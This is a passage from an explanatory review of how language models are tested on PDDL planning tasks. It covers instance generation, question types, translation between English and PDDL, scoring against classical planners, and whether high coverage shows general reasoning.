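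### New instances and new domains

Generating new instances guards against memorised answers, since no model could have learned the answer to the five-block instance above if nobody had published it. A model could still know a general method for solving Blocksworld, though, and Katz and colleagues cite evidence that leading models have memorised the PDDL of well-known domains.

A new domain tests more, because the model has to work from rules it has not met before. But the new domain may differ only superficially from a familiar one. For example, a domain about a crane that stacks containers in a port could have exactly the same actions as Blocksworld. Experiments with renaming can test whether models recognise a familiar domain under different names.

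Creating a new domain also takes a lot of work, because someone has to write its rules, write an instance generator, and check that the generated instances make sense. *Domain-Independent Instance Generation for Classical Planning* (Grundke, Helmert and Röger, 2025) automates part of this work. The designer adds formal rules for which instances are legal, and a general-purpose logic solver finds instances that satisfy them.

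The method works well for small instances. *Domain-Independent Instance Generation* (2025) reports that it produced 1,057 Blocksworld instances with 26 objects, when only 6 were needed. For large sizes, it ran out of time or memory and produced none. The 2023 competition used Blocksworld instances with up to 500 objects, and generating instances that large still requires a hand-written generator.

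### PDDL tasks as training data

The tools that produce tests can also produce training data. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) used them to train process reward models, which score each step of another model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. People or language models labelled earlier training data for such models, and both make mistakes. In this paper, a program assigned the scores by fixed rules, with help from an optimal planner.

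| What the action does | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a precondition | 0 | Picking up A while C is on top of it |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 | Pushing a Sokoban box against a wall when its goal is elsewhere |
| Forces a return to an earlier state | 0.5 | Picking up B first in the three-block task, so that the hand has to put it back |
| Is legal but wastes time | 0.75 | Driving the longer of two routes |
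| Belongs to a shortest plan | 1 | Lifting C off A |

At each state, the program scored several random actions, then took the planner's best action. This gave 984,974 scored steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains. Pisano and Navigli left out problems with very long plans, mainly because reward models learn poorly from them. The shortest plan for a problem averaged about 8 actions. Adding this data to existing mathematical datasets made the reward models better at judging both mathematical and non-mathematical reasoning.

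They also kept one domain, Rooms, out of the training data to test the models on unseen rules. They split the problems in the other ten domains at random, so Katz and colleagues' warning about copies applies to those splits.

The training domains include Logistics and two versions of Blocksworld, so they overlap with the domains researchers use to test language models. Pisano and Navigli cite work that trained language models on plans by teaching them to reason about which actions are possible and what state each one leads to, though they did not train language models this way themselves. A developer can also let a model attempt any number of generated tasks and reward it whenever a validator accepts its plan.

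A newly generated task may still be familiar to a model. A fresh seed shows that the model did not memorise that particular answer, but if it trained on thousands of tasks from the same generator, a good score may reflect only that training. Developers rarely publish their full training data, so outside researchers often cannot tell whether a model had such training.

Researchers can still design tests that a model is less likely to have practiced. Instances that require much longer plans than those likely to be in the training data show whether a skill extends to greater lengths. Testing on a domain that has been kept private shows whether the model can work from unfamiliar rules. Once the domain is published, though, developers can write a generator for it and train the next model on its tasks.

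## Turning a formal task into a test question

After a generator produces a PDDL file, the test designer must decide what to ask about it and how to word the question, and both decisions affect the score. The obvious choice is to ask for a plan, but the file supports many other questions because, together with the domain, it determines every state that can arise and every action that leads from one state to another.

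### Nine questions about three blocks

In the three-block instance, C starts on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program can check the answer to each question below.

| Question | A correct answer | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Which plan reaches the goal? | The six-action plan, or any other valid plan | Run the plan through a validator |
| Which actions are possible now? | Unstack C from A; pick up B | Test the precondition of every ground action |
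| What changes if the hand unstacks C from A? | C is now in the hand and A is clear; C is no longer on A or clear, and the hand is no longer empty | Apply the transition rule |
| If "pick up A" replaces step 4 of the six-action plan, which step fails first? | Step 4, because the hand already holds B | Run the plan until a precondition fails |
| Which fact can never become true? | A is on A | Search the reachable states |
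| Which action can never become possible? | Stack A on A | Search the reachable states |
| Which fact must every plan make true along the way? | C is in the hand | Look for a plan that avoids the fact |
| Which action brings the goal closer? | Unstack C from A | Compare the shortest plans before and after |
| Which steps are unnecessary if the plan starts by picking up B and putting it down again? | Those two steps | Remove them and validate the rest |

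A program can check some of these answers with only a few lookups, but questions about what can never happen are harder to check. In a problem with three blocks, the program can visit all 22 reachable states and confirm that no block is ever on itself. In general, deciding whether a fact can become true is as hard as planning.

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) use a shortcut to find impossible facts for *ACPBench Hard*, a benchmark that includes the last eight questions in the table. They let actions add facts but never delete any, and apply actions until nothing new appears. Any fact still missing can never become true in the real task, but a fact that appears may also be impossible. For example, if the hand picks up A and no fact is deleted, A still counts as clear, so the hand can stack A on itself. The shortcut therefore misses the impossible fact in the table. To avoid wrong answer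 keys, Kokel and colleagues ask for an impossible fact only in states where they already know one or know that none exists. If a model names a fact they have not stored as impossible, they run a planner to try to make it true, and if the planner succeeds, the model's answer is wrong.

In planning, a landmark is a fact that every plan for a task must make true. To test whether "C is in the hand" is a landmark, Kokel and colleagues' method adds a marker fact, "the hand has never held C", to both the initial state and the goal. Every action that lifts C deletes the marker, and no action restores it. The altered task has no plan, so every plan for the original task must lift C. The three-block task has five landmarks besides the facts in its initial state and goal: each of the three blocks is in the hand at some point, A becomes clear, and C is on the table. Three other candidates, such as "A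 is on C", are not landmarks because they never become true during the six-action plan.

To check an answer about which action brings the goal closer, the checker needs the length of the shortest plan that remains after each action. Unstacking C leaves five actions to go, while picking up B leaves seven, because the hand has to put B back first. Like a request for a shortest plan, this question is therefore limited to instances that an optimal planner can handle.

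### Testing the steps separately

An invalid plan does not show which ability a model lacks, so the same group's earlier *ACPBench* (2024) tested seven of these question types separately, using yes/no and multiple-choice questions in 13 domains. Guessing gets about half of the yes/no questions right and a quarter of those with four options. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, did no better than guessing when asked whether an action was possible, scoring 48% on yes/no questions and 25% on multiple-choice ones.

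A planner has no list of four options to choose from, so ACPBench Hard asks models to write the answers themselves. It keeps the 13 domains, adds the question about the next action, and has ten questions of each type per domain, 1,040 in total. Kokel and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they show how much the question types differ in difficulty.

| Question type | GPT-4o | Best score | Best model |
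|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of an action | 78% | 89% | o1-preview |
| Next action toward the goal | 55% | 80% | o1-preview |
| First impossible step in a plan | 62% | 78% | o1-mini |
| A fact that can never be true | 32% | 68% | GPT OSS 120B |
| Removing unnecessary steps | 54% | 65% | DeepSeek V3 |
| Landmarks | 29% | 56% | o1-preview |
| All possible actions | 25% | 44% | o1-preview |
| An action that can never be possible | 1% | 13% | GPT OSS 120B |

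Oddly, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview could usually choose a good next action but could list all the possible actions less than half the time. This is partly because the marking gives no credit for a list with one missing or extra action. A model that judges each of 20 candidate actions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only 36% of the time. When Kokel and colleagues gave credit for overlap between the model's list and the correct one, o1-preview's score rose from 44% to 57%.

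Wrong answers can also show how close a model came to the right one. o1-preview scored only 26% on finding the first impossible step in a plan, far behind the smaller o1-mini. But 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by one, so it had apparently found roughly the right place. Counting from zero instead of one can't explain all of these errors, because some answers were too high and others too low.

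Some of the low scores may be due to a limit on answer length. Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, and reasoning models often write far more than that before they answer. This may explain why DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored below the ordinary model DeepSeek V3 on six of the eight question types.

A model could answer all the separate questions well and still fail to combine the steps into a long plan. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) comes closer to testing this ability by asking about sequences of up to 19 actions in eight competition domains. However, a wrong answer about 19 actions is harder to trace to a particular mistake, and Kokel and colleagues criticise the benchmark for using a language model to grade its open-ended answers.

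### From PDDL to English

Most of these tests describe the task in English. The simplest way is with a template, a sentence with gaps that a program fills in. For `on`, the template might be "block ___ is on top of block ___", and the program adds the names. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses templates to describe about 460,000 solvable tasks in 13 domains. Templates give the same fact the same wording every time, but someone has to write them for each domain, and the result can sound stiff.

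Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, gave this job to a language model. Their system, AutoPlanBench, works in stages:

1. A language model turns each predicate into a phrase. For example, `(at ?obj ?loc)` becomes "?obj is at ?loc".
2. A program joins these phrases into English preconditions and effects for each action.
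3. The language model uses them to write a phrase for the action, such as "drive truck ... from location ... to location ... in the same city".
4. A program assembles the full description and gives objects clearer names, so that `t0` becomes `truck_0`.

Because a program assembles the description, no precondition or effect gets lost. The phrases can still be wrong, because the program checks that each one contains the right variables but not that it means the right thing. For example, `(on ?x ?y)` does not indicate by itself which block is on top. If the language model wrote "?y is on ?x", the check would pass, and the three-block goal would become "B is on A and C is on B". A model that followed the English would build the tower upside down, and the validator would reject its plan.

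Short names cause similar trouble. A competition domain about preparing snacks for a film has an action called `get-pop`, where "pop" means a soft drink. A translator that sees the name without the rest of the domain could think it means getting a population. The answer key comes from the PDDL, but the model being tested gets only the English translation, so such mistakes usually lower its score.

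Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues (2026) write in *ALPSBench* that translations from the early version of AutoPlanBench are often error-prone because they misinterpret variable names or the meaning of a domain. Stein and colleagues, who built AutoPlanBench, found that models scored about as well with its automatic descriptions as with the English that Valmeekam and colleagues had written by hand for three domains. This is some evidence that the translations are reliable for those three domains, but they are widely known, and a language model is more likely to misread an obscure one.

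Researchers disagree on whether English helps. Stein and colleagues found that models often planned better from the English descriptions in AutoPlanBench than from PDDL. In ACPBench Hard, DeepSeek V3 averaged 39% with English alone, 44% with PDDL alone and 47% with both. The English in the two benchmarks contains different information, which may explain the disagreement. AutoPlanBench spells out every precondition and effect. The example that Kokel and colleagues print from ACPBench Hard describes trucks driving within a city and aeroplanes flying between airports, but it does not list the preconditions for loading a package, so the PDDL gives a model rules that it would otherwise have to guess.

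### Asking the model to write the PDDL

A designer can also reverse the test by giving the model an English description and asking for the PDDL. This matters in practice because a planner could then find the plan, and the language model would only have to translate. It is hard to check whether the model's PDDL is correct.

Suppose a model overlooks that C starts on A and writes this initial state for the three blocks:

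```
(:init (ontable a) (ontable b) (ontable c)
       (clear a) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
```

The file follows PDDL's grammar, and a planner solves it by putting B on C and then A on B. A validator accepts the plan because it checks the plan against the model's file. In the intended task, the hand cannot pick up A because C is on top of it. Neither the planner nor the validator has access to the English description, so neither can detect the mistake.

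Comparing the file with a reference line by line also fails, because two different files can state the same problem. The reference goal for the three blocks lists `(on a b)` and `(on b c)`. A model might add `(ontable c)` and `(clear a)` without changing the problem, because both facts are true whenever the tower is finished.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that checks whether two PDDL problem files describe the same task. It turns the initial state and goal of each file into a graph, with a node for each object and each fact. It then adds to the goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two files' graphs identical. Adding these goal facts efficiently requires code for each domain, and Zuo and colleagues wrote it for three: Blocksworld, one in which a robot carries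 balls between rooms, and a simplified floor-painting domain.

Planetarium contains 145,918 pairs of text descriptions and PDDL problems. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% followed the grammar and 94.4% could be solved by a planner, but only 24.8% stated the right problem. A test that counted solvable files as correct would have overestimated GPT-4o's accuracy almost fourfold.

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models up to three attempts at each file, with feedback from a parser, a planner, VAL and a language model acting as critic. On about 60 Planetarium tasks, 93% of GPT-5.5's final files and all of Claude Opus 4.7's described the right problem. Most were already right on the first attempt, so the feedback accounts for little of the improvement.

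For tasks with numbers and durations, the checks accepted at least 93% of the two models' files, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. Some of the files that didn't match probably stated the wrong problem, for example by leaving out a starting value or the quantity that the plan should minimise. Others may have been correct but written differently. The equivalence test does not cover these domains, so Rosa and colleagues could only compare the files' contents, allowing for renamed objects. On three ordinary domains, a single worked example raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 67% to 98%, though the planner could solve all its files either way. The model may have learned the reference's conventions from the example more than the meaning of the task. The example raised Opus 4.7's match rate only from 61% to 67%.

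Language models do not yet judge such files reliably. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts from their main experiment by hand and agreed with 13. The critic was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

### Writing the rules as well as the problem

In Planetarium, the model receives a finished domain file and writes only the problem file. Writing the domain's actions is harder. Because models have often memorised familiar domains such as Blocksworld, Tantakoun and colleagues wrote 24 new domains by hand, and they plan to keep the reference files private.

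Nine models received descriptions of each domain's types and predicates, plus varying amounts of information about its actions. The test compared each model's domain with the reference by generating up to 100 plans from each for two problems and checking whether each domain accepted the other's plans. The best combination of model and method produced a matching domain for only 5 of the 16 domains tested. The models included GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, but none of the largest models of 2026.

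The low number partly reflects how little information the models had. In that best result, the model received only the names and parameters of the actions. The name `pick-up` does not specify whether a hand can hold two blocks, so a sensible answer could still differ from the reference.

In the eight hardest domains, which used features such as conditional effects, the most common mismatch was a domain that allowed too much, often because its actions lacked preconditions. When Tantakoun and colleagues asked models to find faults in actions, the models were also worse at spotting missing conditions than extra ones.

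*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tests generated PDDL by running plans instead of comparing files. The system writes both the domain and the problem, and the model must work out preconditions and effects from a short description. A planner then finds a plan, and a separate simulator runs it under the original rules. In one domain, a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, and models often left out the rule that a ring under another ring cannot move. The simulator rejects plans that depend on this mistake.

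With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system solved 95 of 106 problems, or 89.6%. When the same model wrote the plans itself after reasoning step by step, it solved 74.5%, and none of the problems with more than 100 objects. With a planner, the model doesn't have to write a long plan correctly. Running the plan shows that it works, but not that all the rules are right. A domain that wrongly lets the arm move a covered ring can still lead to a valid plan if the planner doesn't use that move.

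### English tasks with a hidden PDDL model

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, had GPT-5 describe them in English, and compared the descriptions with the files by hand. The models under test saw only the English. Three of the five domains were standard: Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The two new domains involved assigning traffic to servers with limited capacity and placing hospital patients in suitable beds. The researchers replaced object names in the standard domains with random strings to make recall less likely, but kept the action names meaningful.

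Each domain had eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. The unsolvable tasks came from small changes to solvable ones, such as removing the only truck in the destination city or requiring blocks to be stacked in a circle. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks had between 2 and 63 actions.

The researchers tested each model in two ways. In the first, the model wrote a whole plan or declared the task unsolvable. They used six prompting methods, from a plain request to Tree of Thoughts, which makes the model compare several partial plans. In the second, the model acted step by step and could query the current state at any time. They tried three designs for this: a basic agent, one that kept notes on its rejected calls, and one in which a second copy of the model reviewed each action. Testing four models with all nine methods on 50 tasks gave 1,800 attempts.

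| Model | Best score, whole plan | Best score, step by step | Unsolvable tasks recognised, of 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1 |

The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the GPT-4o mini version from July 2024, so both were more than two years old at the time of the study. Google released the two Gemini models in early 2025. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left out reasoning models because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for models without built-in reasoning. The scores are therefore evidence about those methods, but they are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

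The evidence that the prompting methods helped was weak. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering raised its score from 57.5% to 77.5%. But with only 40 solvable tasks, no difference between methods was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain request and lowered the scores of three of the four models.

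All four models did worse when they acted step by step than when they wrote out a plan, though acting step by step should not have been harder. An agent could gather all the information in four calls, work out a whole plan, and then carry it out. The limit on calls was high enough for every successful plan in the study. An illegal action ended the attempt, but it would also have made a written plan invalid.

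The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the attempts in which they acted at all, they never checked it. This explains why the extra information did not help them, but not why they did worse than models that could not check the state at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the agents committed to actions one at a time before they had a complete plan. One way to test this would be to make an agent write out its whole plan before its first action.

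The models recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), although they had instructions for reporting one. When they wrote whole plans, 13 of their 22 correct reports concerned a single Gripper task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, mostly because they rarely called any task impossible, which they did only 33 times in 1,800 attempts.

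Reasoning models have also had trouble recognising unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld instances. A benchmark that contains only solvable tasks cannot detect this weakness, because it does not penalise a model for always proposing a plan.

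## How language models score on freshly generated tasks

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT models on Blocksworld instances with three to five blocks and checked the plans with VAL. GPT-4, then the best language model, solved about a third of the instances. Across all the domains, which included disguised versions of Blocksworld, it solved about 12% of tasks on average. A worked example with the state written out before every step raised its Blocksworld score only from 206 to 214 out of 600. The researchers also trained the older GPT-3 on 1,000 solved instances, after which it solved 122 of the 600.

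Models improved quickly after that. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from past competitions. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4%, while the planner Fast Downward solved all but two. But the problems had been public for more than a decade, and Goebel and Zips could not tell whether the models had worked out their plans or remembered them.

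### The 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reduced this problem in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* by generating new instances, on which they tested three models. The 2026 version, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer models and two stronger planners.

The test used eight domains from the 2023 competition, with 45 newly generated instances of each, their sizes drawn from the same ranges as the competition's test set. Each prompt contained the domain and the instance in PDDL, some general instructions, a checklist of common mistakes, and a solved example from each of two other domains. The model had one attempt per task and could not use tools. Any plan that passed validation with VAL counted. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

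| System | Type | Tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 |
| DecStar | Planner | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out four months apart, in April and August 2025. The main difference between them is probably that only GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. In the 2025 version, two other reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 157 and 155 tasks.

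GPT-5 and LAMA have nearly the same total, but they solved different kinds of tasks:

| Domain | What the plan must do | Largest instance | LAMA, of 45 | GPT-5, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 18 | 38 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 |
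| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by lift | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 |

Among the strongest systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Rovers, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

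In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate, picking up spanners on the way. Each spanner can tighten only one nut, so if the worker arrives with too few, the task can no longer be solved. Many planners, including LAMA, estimate the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never delete facts. Under that assumption, one spanner can tighten every nut, so the estimate gives the planner no reason to collect a second. The longest Spanner plan that LAMA found has 21 actions.

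### What the answers cost

LAMA ran on a single processor core. Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, over 100 times the planners' memory limit. Their 2025 experiments cost about $9 for DeepSeek R1 and $100 for GPT-5. If those sums cover both the 360 tasks and their renamed copies, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per task.

GPT-5 answered every prompt within 30 minutes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every prompt within 10. DeepSeek R1 took longer than 30 minutes on a few renamed tasks, and all of those answers were wrong.

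### What a coverage total depends on

Coverage is the usual measure in such comparisons, partly because it can be computed for almost any system. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) restored 29 planners from 28 years of competitions and ran them on 42 domains. It used coverage because that was the only measure all the planners had been designed to maximise. Even so, some planners sacrifice coverage for other goals. For example, DecStar, which won the 2023 contest for finding plans quickly, leaves out a technique that would help it solve more tasks in some domains.

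Coverage also adds up results from domains that have little in common, so the total depends on which domains the researchers choose. If Corrêa and colleagues had left out Spanner, Scorpion Maidu would have beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro by 204 to 200. Without Rovers, Gemini would have won by 229 to 203. The tie between GPT-5 and LAMA depends even more on the choice of domains. Of the 70 possible sets of four of the eight domains, GPT-5 would lead on 35 and LAMA on 34, and they would tie on one.

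Comparisons between planners have the same weakness. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2002) ran ten trials, each ranking 13 planners by the number of problems they solved in randomly chosen domains. With five domains per trial, only 27% of the pairs of planners kept the same order in all ten trials. With 30 domains, only 56% did. Eight domains are therefore too few to settle which of two closely matched systems is better.

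Chance also affects the scores, because each model had one attempt per task. If Gemini 3.1 Pro were run again on the same 360 tasks, its total could vary with a standard deviation of up to about nine tasks, and its lead over Scorpion Maidu is 11 tasks. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is far too large to be explained by chance or the choice of domains, since GPT-5 solved at least 10 tasks in every domain and GPT-4.1 solved 20 in total.

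The planners in the study were also general-purpose, although the domains came from a contest for planners that learn, which lets them train for up to 24 hours on smaller instances of a domain before the test. On the contest's own 90 Spanner tasks, one such planner solved 73, while several standard general-purpose methods solved 30 each. "Rival state-of-the-art planners" is therefore a fair description if it means planners with no previous exposure to the domain, but it applies less well to planners built or trained for one domain.

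### Models since Gemini 3.1 Pro

Nobody seems to have published results for later models on the 360 tasks, so the scores above are for models that have since been replaced. The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of puzzle.

*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models on 400 puzzles in which the player puts numbered tiles in order on a four-by-four board by sliding them into the one empty cell. Some boards had cells that no tile could enter. The models had to write the whole solution in one answer, without tools, and had three attempts at each board. The shortest solution to each puzzle took between 10 and 60 moves.

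OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board on every attempt, with no illegal moves in 3,600 answers. Smaller models did much worse. On the boards with solutions of up to 40 moves, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 56% of its attempts, and most of its failures were sequences of legal moves that did not reach the goal.

The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which even the strongest models mostly failed to find. On the boards with solutions of up to 40 moves, Astra found a shortest one in 26.7% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in 10.1%. On the longest boards, which needed 50 or 60 moves, Astra used about 71 extra moves on average, making its solutions more than twice as long as necessary. Astra would still get full marks on both sets if only coverage were scored. The boards were also fairly easy, because each had a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer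 to its place. Harder boards require moving some tiles away from their places first.

Newer models therefore look much stronger at producing long valid plans, though the evidence comes from only one puzzle. This strength may not carry over to other tasks. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning about topological properties such as order, enclosure and knots. On its planning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest on the PDDL tasks, averaged 4.2%, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8%. Even on the easy level, Astra solved 82%, against nearly 100% for humans. But Gemini also averaged only 19% on the reasoning tasks, which suggests that it had trouble understanding the situations, so its low planning score may not be due to poor planning.

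### From valid plans to general reasoning

Corrêa and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from their scores than that some models can plan. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A program verified every answer.
2. The instances were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers.
3. The domains are diverse, and each demands different abilities.
4. Therefore, strong performance is evidence of general reasoning ability.

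The researchers stated this conclusion cautiously in 2025, writing that strong performance "may then indicate" such ability, and more firmly in 2026. They support it by noting that the models produced valid plans of more than 500 steps, in which one wrong action would have invalidated the whole plan, and that the models still solved many tasks after all the names had been replaced with random strings.

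The first premise is secure, because VAL's known bugs concern unusual cases and these are ordinary competition-style domains. The point about long plans also depends on verification. If a model got each step right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, it would complete a 500-step plan only about 61% of the time. A model that writes such plans must therefore track the state very reliably, which is a real achievement. However, verifying a plan does not show how the model found it.

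Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that none of the tasks is online, but they consider it unlikely that any are. New tasks prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but it could still use memorised methods, since the domains and their generators are public.

Something similar happens with planners, which have no training text to remember. Howe and Dahlman asked developers which domains they had used while building their planners, and found that eight of the nine planners they checked did significantly better on those domains than on others. One solved 46% of the problems from its development domains and 17% of the rest. Developers can produce this gap without storing any answers, by adjusting a program until it works on the problems they are using. Training a language model on planning tasks could have the same effect.

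The third premise is the most doubtful. The eight domains look diverse, with sandwiches, lifts, planets and paint, but several have a simple strategy that always produces a valid plan:

- In Blocksworld, a solver can put every block on the table and rebuild.
- In Spanner, the worker can pick up every spanner along the corridor.
- In Miconic, the lift can carry one passenger at a time.
- In Transport, one vehicle can deliver the packages one by one.

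None of these strategies requires comparing alternatives, so they all test careful bookkeeping. This makes GPT-5's perfect score in Spanner less surprising. The strategy there can be stated in one sentence, and the planners struggle because they search without it.

No simple strategy is known for Sokoban, and deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete. In both Sokoban and Floortile, a careless move can make a task unsolvable. GPT-5 solved 25 of the 90 tasks in these two domains (28%) and 180 of the 270 in the other six (67%). This may be because the model mostly succeeds by following recipes, or only because the tasks in these two domains are harder. LAMA, which has no recipes, had a similar gap, solving 34% of the tasks in these two domains and 64% in the other six.

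Using these strategies may still involve reasoning, because the PDDL files do not contain them. A person who read the Spanner file for the first time, noticed that the worker can't walk back, and decided to collect every spanner would be reasoning. A model might do the same, or it might have read about the domain, and it would earn the same 45 points either way. Scores on renamed tasks only partly distinguish these two cases.

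Uneven scores across domains don't settle whether a model's planning ability is general. Planners are general by design, since they accept any PDDL task in the fragment they support, but their scores are also very uneven. Lequen and colleagues found that System R, from 2000, solved all 30 instances of a 2008 domain, while almost all other planners, including most of those from 2023, solved 20 or fewer. If a planner can be general despite its weakness in Spanner, then a model's weakness in Rovers doesn't show that the model isn't general.

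The harder question is whether "general reasoning ability" is one thing that a total could measure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, studied this with the eight question types of ACPBench Hard. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With a single ability θ and difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is

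σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

With two abilities that a question requires jointly, it is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

In the second formula, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a model is 2 units above the difficulty on the first ability and 2 units below it on the second. The formula gives it a 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%, chance of success. If the two abilities were added instead, the chance would be 50%.

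The version with two joint abilities fitted the answers best after a penalty for extra complexity. One ability covers local questions, such as which actions are possible and what they change. The other covers questions about the whole space of states, such as which facts can never become true and which must be true at some point in every plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second.

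The two-ability version fit modestly better, predicting 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7% for a single ability. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest ones. If it does, a high score on tasks with simple strategies could come mostly from the first ability and would be poor evidence about the second.

The scores of Corrêa and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that, by early 2026, a language model could read the formal rules of a domain and write long, correct plans without help, about as often as strong general-purpose planners. They don't show whether a model could do the same in a domain new to both the model and its developers, and testing more instances of the same eight domains wouldn't show this either.

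### When a model may write code or call a planner

The evaluation banned tools because a model with access to Scorpion Maidu could have passed it the PDDL files and solved the same 234 tasks without doing any planning itself. If a model with a planner got the tasks in English, it would still have to write the PDDL, and the test would mostly measure that translation.

Letting a model write its own code is a more interesting case, because the code has to contain some knowledge of the domain. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models for a heuristic, which is a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A planner uses the estimates to decide which states to explore first. The method works like this:

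1. The model receives a domain, two example instances, and sample heuristics for two other domains. It writes a heuristic in Python.
2. The researchers repeat the request until they have 25 candidates.
3. A simple planner tries all the candidates on small training instances, and the researchers keep the best one.
4. The planner uses that heuristic on new and much larger instances. In Blocksworld, the largest training instance had 29 blocks and the largest test instance 488.

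A bad heuristic cannot cause an invalid plan, because the planner itself applies the actions and checks their preconditions. A misleading estimate only wastes time by sending the planner to the wrong states first. This removes the main weakness of asking a model for the plan directly, which is that the plan may be invalid.

With heuristics written by DeepSeek R1, a slow planner written in Python for teaching solved 373 of the competition's 720 test tasks in the eight domains. With a standard heuristic, the same planner solved 243 and a fast planner written in C++ solved 295. All the experiments cost about $7. The same researchers later added GPT-5 to their online leaderboard, and its heuristics solved 450 tasks. Fast Downward Stone Soup, a 2023 planner that combines many methods, solved 448, and LAMA solved 396.

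LAMA solved 55% of the 720 competition tasks and 57% of the 360 new ones, so the two sets are about equally hard and GPT-5's results on them can be roughly compared. GPT-5 solved 57% of the new tasks when it wrote the plans itself, and a planner using its heuristics solved 62.5% of the competition tasks. The difference in coverage is small, but GPT-5 has to write heuristics only once per domain, and the planner can then use them on any number of tasks without calling the model again.

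Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, went further and asked for heuristics so good that no search is necessary. The planner repeatedly moves to a state with a lower estimate until it reaches the goal. This fails if it reaches a state where no action leads to a lower estimate. A program checks the training tasks for such states and gives the model the first one it finds.

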